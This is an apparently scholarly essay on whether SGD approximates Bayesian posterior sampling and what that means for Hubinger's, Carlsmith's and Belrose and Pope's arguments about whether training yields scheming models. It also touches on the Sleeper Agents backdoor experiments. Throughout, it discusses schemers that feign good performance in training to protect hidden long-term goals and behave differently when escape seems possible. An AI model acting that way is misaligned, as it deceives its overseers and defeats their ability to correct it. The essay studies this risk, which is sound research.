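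Low path dependence is also different from posterior sampling. If a posterior gave two very different functions a probability of one half each, sampling from it would produce very different models from similar runs. Part of Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised quite differently. Separate draws from one posterior could also differ in this way. Conversely, an optimiser could reach the same function every time even if the posterior gave that function almost no probability.

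Schemers' one disadvantage in Hubinger's analysis is the extra computation they need to work out that good behaviour serves their long-term goal. He doesn't expect this to rule them out, because he thinks a strong preference for fast models would make networks generalise badly. In an experiment on translation, the smallest models that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. He therefore predicts that developers who want capable models will avoid such a preference.

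Hubinger expresses how strongly training favours schemers in "bits underwater". If training were exact posterior sampling, we could read these bits as odds. At 10 bits, schemers would be 1,024 times as probable as non-schemers, and training a thousand networks would have about a 62 percent chance of producing at least one non-schemer, though someone would still have to identify it. At 10,000 bits, the odds in favour of schemers would be about 10^3010 to one. Hubinger says it is unclear which figure is closer to the truth.

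### Carlsmith's counting and simplicity arguments

Carlsmith's estimate is about 25 percent for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been through standard pretraining and human feedback on long, varied tasks. He discusses a strict counting argument, which runs as follows:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
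2. Schemers can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, SGD is more likely to select a model from the larger group.
5. SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

The sampling claim supports step 4, that SGD favours the larger group, if "more" means more weight space, since a posterior sampler favours the group that occupies more of it. But then the range of possible goals isn't enough to establish step 3, because a thousand goals could together occupy less weight space than one. If "more" means a larger number of distinct functions, step 3 is easier to defend, but step 4 conflicts with the sampling claim, because the prior gives some functions vastly more probability than others.

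Carlsmith relies more on a looser version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that many goals would lead a model to scheme, and he knows of no strong reason to think that SGD avoids them, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is not especially principled. The argument includes no claim about how SGD samples, and it would matter much less if we had good evidence about what SGD favours.

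Carlsmith's simplicity argument is closer to Hubinger's. Schemers can have so many different goals that SGD can select a very simple one. Carlsmith gives two possible reasons why SGD might favour simplicity. The one he finds most compelling, which doesn't depend on posterior sampling, is that a simpler algorithm uses fewer weights and leaves more of the network free to improve performance in other ways. The other reason assumes that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling, as Mingard and colleagues argue. If it does, and random weights favour simple functions, then SGD favours simple functions even before they improve the reward.

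Carlsmith says he hasn't examined this evidence in depth. One result behind it is Levin's bound, which limits the prior probability of complex functions, and he suspects the bound is close to vacuous. We can give short codes to the probable outcomes of any distribution, so "simple" might just mean "probable". The bound has more content than that, because such a code only works for someone who knows the distribution. A function's complexity can therefore exceed −log₂ P(f) by roughly the length of a description of the distribution. That description is short for a network with Gaussian weights but could be enormous for an arbitrary distribution.

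Carlsmith thinks the simplicity advantage of schemers is probably very small. Schemers and non-schemers both need to understand concepts like honesty and reward, so a schemer can be simpler only in how it turns a concept into a goal. A model with 2^50 concepts can label each one with 50 bits. Assuming one weight per bit, he estimates that pointing to a non-schemer's goal takes at most about 50 extra weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

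This is reassuring if simplicity matters only because it frees up capacity, but much less so if SGD samples from a prior in which each extra bit halves a function's probability. A 50-bit advantage would then make the simpler model 2^50, or about 10^15, times as probable. Bayesian sampling would also magnify the disadvantages of scheming. Fifty bits is about 35 nats, so with a graded likelihood, a schemer would lose the whole advantage if its extra reasoning raised its total loss over training by 35 nats. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning hurts a schemer substantially more than a simpler goal helps it.

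Carlsmith also doubts that training entirely about gold coins would tend to produce schemers that want hydrogen. SGD should do this if it selects very strongly for simple goals, the path of training doesn't matter, and "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal. Most accounts of scheming instead describe goals with some connection to training, such as collecting gold things for ever.

Strong selection for simplicity could remove the motive for scheming. In the usual account, a schemer performs well so that training will leave its goal alone. If SGD keeps replacing goals with simpler ones anyway, good performance doesn't protect the goal. According to Carlsmith, Hubinger replies that a model can reason that it might be the kind SGD favours, and so should make sure its loss is also low. Carlsmith isn't convinced that a model would reason this way if it could tell that goals simpler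 than its own were available.

### Arguments that follow the path of training

Hubinger thinks schemers are also likely if path dependence is high. In his account, a model first learns rough substitutes for the developers' goal, such as going to the right of the screen. It also learns about the world, including how its own training works, until its understanding of the developers' goal is more accurate than the substitutes. SGD can then improve performance by getting the model to act on that understanding. It could replace the substitutes with a pointer to the developers' goal, but Hubinger expects the pointer to need many small corrections. He thinks turning the substitutes into long-term goals is easier, because the model then has its own reason to act on everything it knows about what the developers want.

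Carlsmith calls a similar account the "nearest max-reward goal" story and has two main doubts about it. The first is that SGD makes small changes, each of which has to improve performance, and changing a goal from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins for ever" might bring no benefit until the change is complete. The second is that the developers' goal may be closer than any schemer's goal, because training has been pushing the model towards it from the start.

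He takes another path-based account more seriously. In this account, a model might acquire a long-term goal by accident, because pursuing it went along with high reward, and only later start to game its training. The main gap is that the account doesn't explain why the model would acquire a goal that extends beyond the training episode. Developers could also train against such goals before the model understands its situation, although they might not think of every such goal or know when the model starts to understand its situation.

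None of these accounts needs SGD to sample from the posterior. Exact sampling would undermine them, because the probability of each final model would depend only on the prior and the data, not on whether the model learned about its training before or after it acquired its goals. Carlsmith makes a similar point when he warns that the path may not matter if SGD will eventually find whichever kind of model it most favours. Evidence against P_SGD ≈ P_B therefore weakens the arguments from volume but allows for the arguments from path dependence, so it is not necessarily evidence against scheming.

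### Would the same reasoning predict overfitting?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks the counting argument by constructing a parallel argument that SGD should produce networks that overfit. The parallel argument's premise is that there are more ways to overfit than to generalise, because networks that generalise have to compute fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can do almost anything on new inputs.

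They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible addition problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training examples. The network generalised, even though the share of these functions that get more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

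Belrose and Pope cite experiments showing that networks can represent functions that generalise badly. The experiments used "poisoned" networks, like the one Scherlis and Belrose measured, which fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have reason to favour some. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. It gives the right probabilities for a die if we count its faces, but if we count all the orientations in which the die could come to rest, it wrongly predicts that dice will often stand on their corners. Belrose and Pope conclude that we should put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps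 0.1 percent or less.

Belrose and Pope consider rescuing the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. This might justify indifference about goals if an AI had a separate goal component that explained its behaviour. They reject that picture, arguing that a network learns many habits that depend on context and that "goal" is a label we apply to patterns in its behaviour. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument, because if indifference is invalid in general, the counting argument fails whatever goals turn out to be.

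Both disputes are easier to state in terms of a posterior over functions. We don't need a principle of indifference, because the distribution of the starting weights determines each function's probability. We also don't need to decide whether goals are real, because two models with different goals count as different functions only if they would behave differently on some input.

Carlsmith replied that the failure of one counting argument doesn't show that we should ignore counts when we know nothing else. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday. It is reasonable to give substantial weight to the possibility that it was Chinese. If the city also has far more cinemas than golf courses, and we learn that Bob played golf, we learn little about his taste in food. Carlsmith argues that Belrose and Pope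 can use the absence of overfitting as evidence against scheming only if they name the property that SGD favours and show that schemers lack it.

Simplicity is an obvious candidate for that property, but Carlsmith worries that it could favour schemers. Belrose and Pope had mocked this argument too, by suggesting that an overfitting network is "simple" because it can output a constant on all new inputs. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant doesn't seem simple, because the network has to contain both behaviours and the switch between them.

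### What should we count?

Hubinger agrees with Belrose and Pope that counting functions doesn't work, but objects that his own arguments count the ways to implement an algorithm. If a program's bits are chosen by coin flips and only the first n bits affect what it does, the program has a probability of 2^−n, because every way of filling in the later bits counts towards it. Fitting a line to points that lie on a line takes fewer bits than memorising each point, so this count correctly predicts that a learner will find the line.

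He then applies the same method to goals. Let a be the number of bits needed to specify the simplest aligned goal. A schemer's goal needs l bits to make it long-term and b more to specify which long-term goal it is, but any such goal can motivate scheming, so schemers as a group have a probability of about 2^−l.

Suppose a is 30, l is 20 and b is 15. Each schemer has a probability of 2^−35, which is less than the aligned model's 2^−30. But there are 2^15 = 32,768 schemers, and their total probability is 2^−20, which is 1,024 times the aligned model's. Comparing only the simplest model of each kind, as Hubinger did in his talk, would have favored the aligned model.

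Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Hubinger had allowed for only one non-scheming goal, and Hubinger agreed. If 4,096 non-scheming goals of 30 bits each also earned full reward, their total probability would be 2^−18, four times that of the schemers, though these goals might not be exactly what the developers wanted.

The essay's side raised the more basic objection that we can't learn how neural networks behave from a calculation about random programs. SGD searches over the weights of a fixed-size network and doesn't generate programs from coin flips. Hubinger answered that he had used programs only to show where the overfitting argument went wrong. He said he would be happy to count over the weights of real networks, but that we don't understand them well enough.

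Hubinger's talk had obscured this point. He had compared the kinds of model to people who follow the Bible for different reasons, and said there was essentially only one possible model with exactly the right values. That can't be a count of weight settings, since many settings compute the same function. Hubinger said he had simplified the presentation. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which also criticises counting arguments, likewise notes that Hubinger and others associated with these arguments do not endorse counting functions.

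The table shows what each argument assumes about SGD and how the sampling claim affects it.

| Argument | What it assumes about SGD | Effect of P_SGD ≈ P_B |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, low path dependence | It favours simpler models | Supports the assumption if the prior favours simplicity |
| Carlsmith, strict counting | It favours the larger group of models | Supports it for volumes of weights, contradicts it for numbers of functions |
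| Carlsmith, hazy counting | We have no strong reason to think it avoids schemers | Not needed |
| Carlsmith, simplicity through freed capacity | It favours algorithms that use fewer weights | Not needed |
| Carlsmith, simplicity through the prior | It keeps the prior's preference for simple functions | Needed |
| Hubinger and Carlsmith, path of training | The order of learning affects the final goal | Contradicts the assumption if exact |
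| Belrose and Pope, overfitting | It does not choose uniformly among fitting functions | Supports the assumption if the prior is lopsided |

### How both sides can appeal to volume

Someone who accepts P_SGD ≈ P_B could still side with Hubinger or with Belrose and Pope. Both sides agree that SGD doesn't treat all fitting functions equally, and the volume of weights would explain why networks rarely overfit. They disagree about which other functions occupy a large volume.

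Hubinger expects scheming entirely because networks don't overfit. He takes this to show that SGD favours compact strategies that explain a lot of data, and he thinks "work out what the developers reward and do it" is one. Belrose and Pope expect the same inductive bias to make scheming less likely. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues suggest that it could escape. They also think networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with long chains of strategic reasoning.

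Much of this depends on whether scheming needs additional weights. Hubinger thinks a schemer can reuse the planning ability that every capable model has, so the extra reasoning takes time but no additional weights. Carlsmith suspects that it may need some. If a schemer needed 50 fewer weights for its simpler goal but 1,000 more to reason about its training, and each weight had to have one particular value out of 256, its volume would be smaller than a non-schemer's by a factor of 2^7,600. If the extra reasoning needed no additional weights, its volume would be larger by a factor of 2^400. Neither has measured how many weights scheming would save or add in a real network.

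Hubinger has pointed instead to the experiments in *Sleeper Agents*, in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave badly in response to a trigger. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. He considers this strong evidence that training won't remove deceptive reasoning. A critic in the discussion replied that a behaviour trained in directly may persist for different reasons from one that a model develops as a means to its own goal. The experiments also start with models that already have the behaviour, so they give no estimate of how often random weights or ordinary training would produce it.

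Recent work on volume gives only limited support to either side, because Mingard and colleagues (2025), Scherlis and Belrose (2025) and Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) do not claim that training samples exactly from the posterior.

Scherlis and Belrose's method could in principle compare a schemer with a non-schemer. It estimates the volume around one trained network, so someone would first need an example of each with the same training performance. Even then, the comparison wouldn't settle the counting argument, which is about the total volume of schemers across all possible goals. In Hubinger's calculation, each schemer could have a smaller volume than the aligned model while schemers as a group had a much larger one.

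## How accurate must the approximation be for those arguments?

The accuracy needed depends on how strongly the posterior favours one class of goals over another. If the posterior makes one class a thousand times as probable as the other, SGD's ratio can differ from that by a factor of ten and the same class will still be more probable. If the posterior ratio is only eight, a difference of that size can reverse the order. We can't infer how large the difference is for goals from the agreement that researchers have measured on test images, because networks with different goals can label those images identically.

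### Posterior odds and a correction

Let A and B be two classes of functions, such as schemers and non-schemers. The odds that training produces A rather than B are

P_SGD(A|S) / P_SGD(B|S) = c × P_B(A|S) / P_B(B|S)

The correction c is the factor by which training favours A over B more than the posterior does. Exact posterior sampling gives c = 1. The table shows what happens if c could be anywhere from 1/10 to 10. The advantages in the table are illustrative, not estimates for real goals.

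| Posterior advantage of A | Odds if c = 1/10 | Odds if c = 1 | Odds if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 102 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 10,240 to 1 |
| 3 bits | 0.8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 80 to 1 |

If the approximation can misstate the odds of A by up to a factor of ten in either direction, a class A with a 10-bit advantage is still far more likely than its rival. With a 3-bit advantage and no other classes, training could produce A in anywhere from 44 to 99 percent of runs. A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, so an error of that size can reverse any smaller advantage.

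Even if each class's probability is right to within a factor of ten, c can be much smaller than 1/10. Suppose the posterior odds are 8 to 1 for A, so A has 89 percent and B has 11 percent. If training cuts A's share tenfold, to 9 percent, B's share rises to 91 percent, about eight times its posterior value. The odds are then about 10 to 1 for B. This reversal can't happen if A has a 10-bit advantage, because B starts with about 0.1 percent, and ten times that is still less than 1 percent.

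### What agreement on test images leaves open

Each "function" that Mingard and colleagues measured is a list of labels for at most 100 test inputs, so it covers many functions that may give different labels on other inputs.

Suppose one such group has a posterior probability of 60 percent, with 54 percentage points belonging to functions in A and 6 to functions in B. If SGD gives 6 points to A and 54 to B, the experiment still records 60 percent for both methods, even though c is 1/81 within this group. Two goals that lead to different behaviour only in new situations always fall into the same group. A single input on which they disagree would separate them, but more test images from the same collection wouldn't provide one.

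Nobody has measured how often SGD finds rare functions. Even among the functions SGD did find in the main MNIST experiment, those that never appeared in a million NNGP draws had, as a group, a correction outside the range in the table. About 2.3 percent of SGD runs ended at these functions. Statisticians estimate the total probability of unseen outcomes from the share of draws whose outcome appeared exactly once. At most about 1,300 of the NNGP's functions can have appeared exactly once, so the unseen functions had a total posterior probability of roughly 0.13 percent or less. SGD therefore produced functions in this group at least 17 times as often as the NNGP would, though the NNGP's infinite width may explain part of the difference.

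One comparison of whole classes of functions had a better result. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* grouped the functions of the seven-input network by complexity and calculated the posterior probability of each level. It compared these probabilities with the results of training networks from 1,000 combinations of starting weights and training sets, and the Bayesian calculation captured the main pattern. The functions cover all 128 possible inputs, including those outside the training set. But 1,000 runs provide little information about a class that training produces less than once in a thousand runs. The comparison also can't distinguish between two goals of equal complexity, because they would fall into the same class.

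### Errors that do not average out

The ratio of a class's SGD probability to its posterior probability is the average of that ratio over the functions in the class, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so random errors can cancel. Suppose a coin flip for each function decides whether its SGD probability is 0.5 or 1.5 times its posterior probability. For a class of 10,000 functions with equal posterior probabilities, the average ratio will usually be within 1 percent of 1. But if every function in A has a ratio of 0.5 and every function in B has a ratio of 1.5, then c is 1/3 however many functions there are.

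The order of learning could cause this kind of shared error. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that when two cues predicted the label equally well, networks relied on the less abstract one, which took fewer training passes to learn when it was the only cue. The paper suggests this happens because training ends at the first good solution it reaches.

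LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that SGD can favour a shortcut over the correct rule. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called XOR, but the third number almost always equals the label. The network has one hidden layer and trains on fresh data at every step. Its weights on the third number grow exponentially fast, and it soon gets most examples right. Those examples then contribute little gradient. With the logistic loss used here, an example with an output of 5 in favour of the correct label contributes about a 75th of the gradient it contributed at an output of zero. The weights that would compute XOR therefore stay small.

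As d grows, accuracy approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions, where the third number is wrong. This happens even when the data would be roughly enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to be rare, but every batch can contain a great many. Four hidden neurons are enough to compute XOR, so with enough exceptions a posterior would favour XOR over the shortcut.

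The result doesn't contradict P_SGD ≈ P_B as Mingard and colleagues define it, because they count only runs that fit every training example, and this network gets the exceptions wrong. It may be more relevant to language models, whose training also stops before convergence. LaBonte and Muthukumar don't compare their result with a posterior. If the training data had no exceptions, the shortcut might well be more probable under the posterior too, since it is the simpler rule. The order of learning would then strengthen the prior's bias towards the shortcut rather than reverse it.

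The shared error could make schemers either more or less likely. A model has to understand its training before it can scheme, and by then it may already have another goal, which would make every kind of schemer less likely. But in Hubinger's path-based account, the same order of events makes schemers more likely.

The choice of optimiser could also change c for a whole class of functions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the uneven mapping from weights to functions, and so lose some of the preference for simple functions. If so, c would favour complex functions more under Adam than under plain SGD.

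### Networks trained on ambiguous data

To measure c, we could choose a task where two rules, A and B, label every training input the same way but label some other inputs differently. We would train many networks, draw many posterior samples for the same architecture and data, and count how many of each follow each rule. If 300 of 1,000 trained networks and 100 of 1,000 posterior samples followed rule B, and the rest followed rule A, c would be about 0.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.33.

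Researchers have done the first half of this several times. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every positive example had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every negative example failed both tests, so a network could learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of each bracket but improper nesting.

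All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary strings, but they disagreed about the new ones:

- 66 networks (24.4 percent) accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Of these, 61 had one layer, 5 had three, and none had two.
- 28 networks (10.4 percent) rejected at least 90 percent of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of these, 15 had two layers and 13 had three.
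- 18 one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, accepted a new string if its first bracket was an opening one.

The first-bracket rule gives the wrong answer for half of the negative training examples, so these 18 networks can't have relied on it for those examples. Some of the networks that ended up counting had also passed through a stage that resembled the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the rule early and later suppress it on ordinary strings, but not on new ones. If they are right, the order of learning affected behaviour in a way that no test on ordinary strings could detect.

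Depth and weight decay strongly affected which rule the networks learned, as did the random seed in deeper networks. These effects are not evidence against posterior sampling. Depth and weight decay change the prior, and seeds can lead to different rules if the posterior gives both substantial probability. Testing whether SGD produces the two rules in the same proportions as the posterior would require posterior samples from the same networks.

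Language models trained to turn statements into questions show a similar split. In "The dog that has barked can sleep", a model can move the first auxiliary verb ("has") or the main one ("can"), and the training data may not show which rule is right. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results from 80 random seeds. When 90 percent of the data favored the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70 percent accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0.

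In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some runs settled on one of two rules, while others kept swinging between them even though their training loss was stable. The share of networks that follow each rule therefore depends on when the experimenter stops training, and the posterior has no equivalent of a stopping time.

An image experiment comes closest to measuring both halves. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made training images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They trained three kinds of network ten times each, and all three kinds relied mainly on colour. Ten runs are too few to measure how often a rare outcome occurs. Even if a network relied on colour in all ten runs, that result would be compatible with it relying on another cue up to 26 percent of the time.

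Scimeca and colleagues also tried to measure how much of weight space corresponds to each cue. They took a network that used a particular cue, moved its weights, retrained it, and checked whether it still used that cue. Networks that used colour could be moved the furthest and still use it after retraining. But this result depends on where the optimiser goes, so it gives further information about P_SGD and does not estimate P_B. They also traced paths of near-zero loss between networks that used different cues, and found that networks along most of the path from colour to orientation used colour. But a path's length is a poor guide to volume in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

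No published study appears to have counted both trained networks and posterior samples on a task like these. The seven-input network would be a good place to start because guess-and-check gives exact posterior samples for it. An experimenter could train it on inputs where the first bit is 1 exactly when the second and third bits differ. Copying the first bit and checking whether the second and third differ would give the same answer on all 64 such inputs and opposite answers on the other 64. This is LaBonte and Muthukumar's task without the exceptions.

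A control experiment could use two rules that each copy one bit. By symmetry, each method should choose the two rules equally often, so any other result would reveal a mistake in the procedure. The experimenter could then vary the learning rate, the stopping time or the order of the examples. The posterior doesn't depend on any of these, so any change in the trained networks' choices would be a change in c.

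For larger networks, the sampler would have to start from random weights, because one that starts from trained networks can inherit SGD's proportions. We might also be able to calculate c without sampling. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group using different algebraic components from one seed to the next. Its open problems include calculating how likely training is to select each component. With that calculation and the same one for the posterior, we could work out c.

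### Which conclusions need the approximation?

Training data alone don't determine a network's goal, and that conclusion requires no assumption about how SGD samples. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is then given an image whose top-left pixel is yellow. Classical learning theory can't rule out the network swapping the two labels, because its guarantees cover only inputs like those in training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the same point to an AI system that we might expect to be safe once deployed because it was trained on safe responses. It uses a version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem, in which a rule that changes at some future moment fits past observations as well as one that never changes.

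The belief that simpler goals are more likely depends on a bias towards simplicity, but that bias could come from the prior, the optimiser or both. Scimeca and colleagues' results support the belief without using posterior samples. They estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 weights could not learn orientation. Their residual networks relied most on colour, followed by size, shape and orientation.

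However, we can't always tell from a description which rule is simpler for a network. In Li and colleagues' experiments, weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. An argument that schemers have simpler goals therefore needs a measure of simplicity that applies to the network in question, even if we are certain that SGD favours simplicity.

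Claiming that schemers are more likely by a specific factor requires much more. We would need to know the total prior probability of each class among models that fit the data, and a limit on c for those classes. We would also need a way to decide which goal each function has. That is hard even in the bracket task, where the researchers designed both rules. By the strict thresholds above, 176 of the 270 networks followed neither counting nor nesting. A real model's behaviour also depends on its beliefs and abilities, so many different functions could have the same goal.

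### Is rough agreement enough?

The best reason to think a rough approximation is enough is that volumes in weight space vary enormously. Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M is one in 10^360,000,000. If the exponents for two classes of networks differed by only a thousandth of a percent of that 360,000,000, one class would have 10^3,600 times the volume of the other, and a correction by a factor of ten, or even a billion, would not matter. Scherlis and Belrose accept that SGD distributes probability wrongly within a single low-loss region. They think it more realistic that SGD divides its probability between regions in proportion to their prior volumes, and this argument depends only on that assumption.

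More data can also increase the advantage. According to the singular learning theory in *Math for AI safety*, if two regions fit the data equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 1, the posterior odds favoring the region with the lower coefficient grow roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. With enough data, these odds would outgrow any fixed correction. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that SGD doesn't necessarily find the posterior's most probable weights, but says the theory has still been a useful guide to how structure develops inside networks.

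But schemers and non-schemers may have almost the same volume on this scale. They could share nearly all their knowledge and abilities, in which case most of those 360 million digits would cancel in the ratio of their volumes. Carlsmith estimated that the lengths of their goal specifications differ by at most about 50 bits, or 15 orders of magnitude in volume.

The correction c could also be enormous. If some feature of training favoured one class by a factor of just 1.001 for each of a million weights, and these factors multiplied, c would be about 10^434. This is only an illustration, but an effect far too small to notice in any one weight could outweigh a 50-bit advantage in this way.

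Known examples show that SGD can almost completely miss the solutions that the posterior favours. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies networks that learn from labels generated by another network. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on solutions whose weights align with the labelling network's. In simulations, these solutions were sometimes hard to reach, and the time Adam or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took to find them grew exponentially with the size of the problem. For a large problem and a realistic training budget, c could be close to zero for the class that holds nearly all of the posterior.

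Researchers can also hide such failures by excluding them. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that networks trained with Adam matched a Bayesian theory partly because the procedure filtered out runs that got stuck in poor solutions. We can learn from the remaining runs how training behaves once it finds a good solution, but not how often it finds one.

Rough agreement is therefore not sufficient just because the volumes are huge. It would be sufficient if two classes of goals differed more in volume than in how training treats them, but nobody has measured either difference for schemers and non-schemers.
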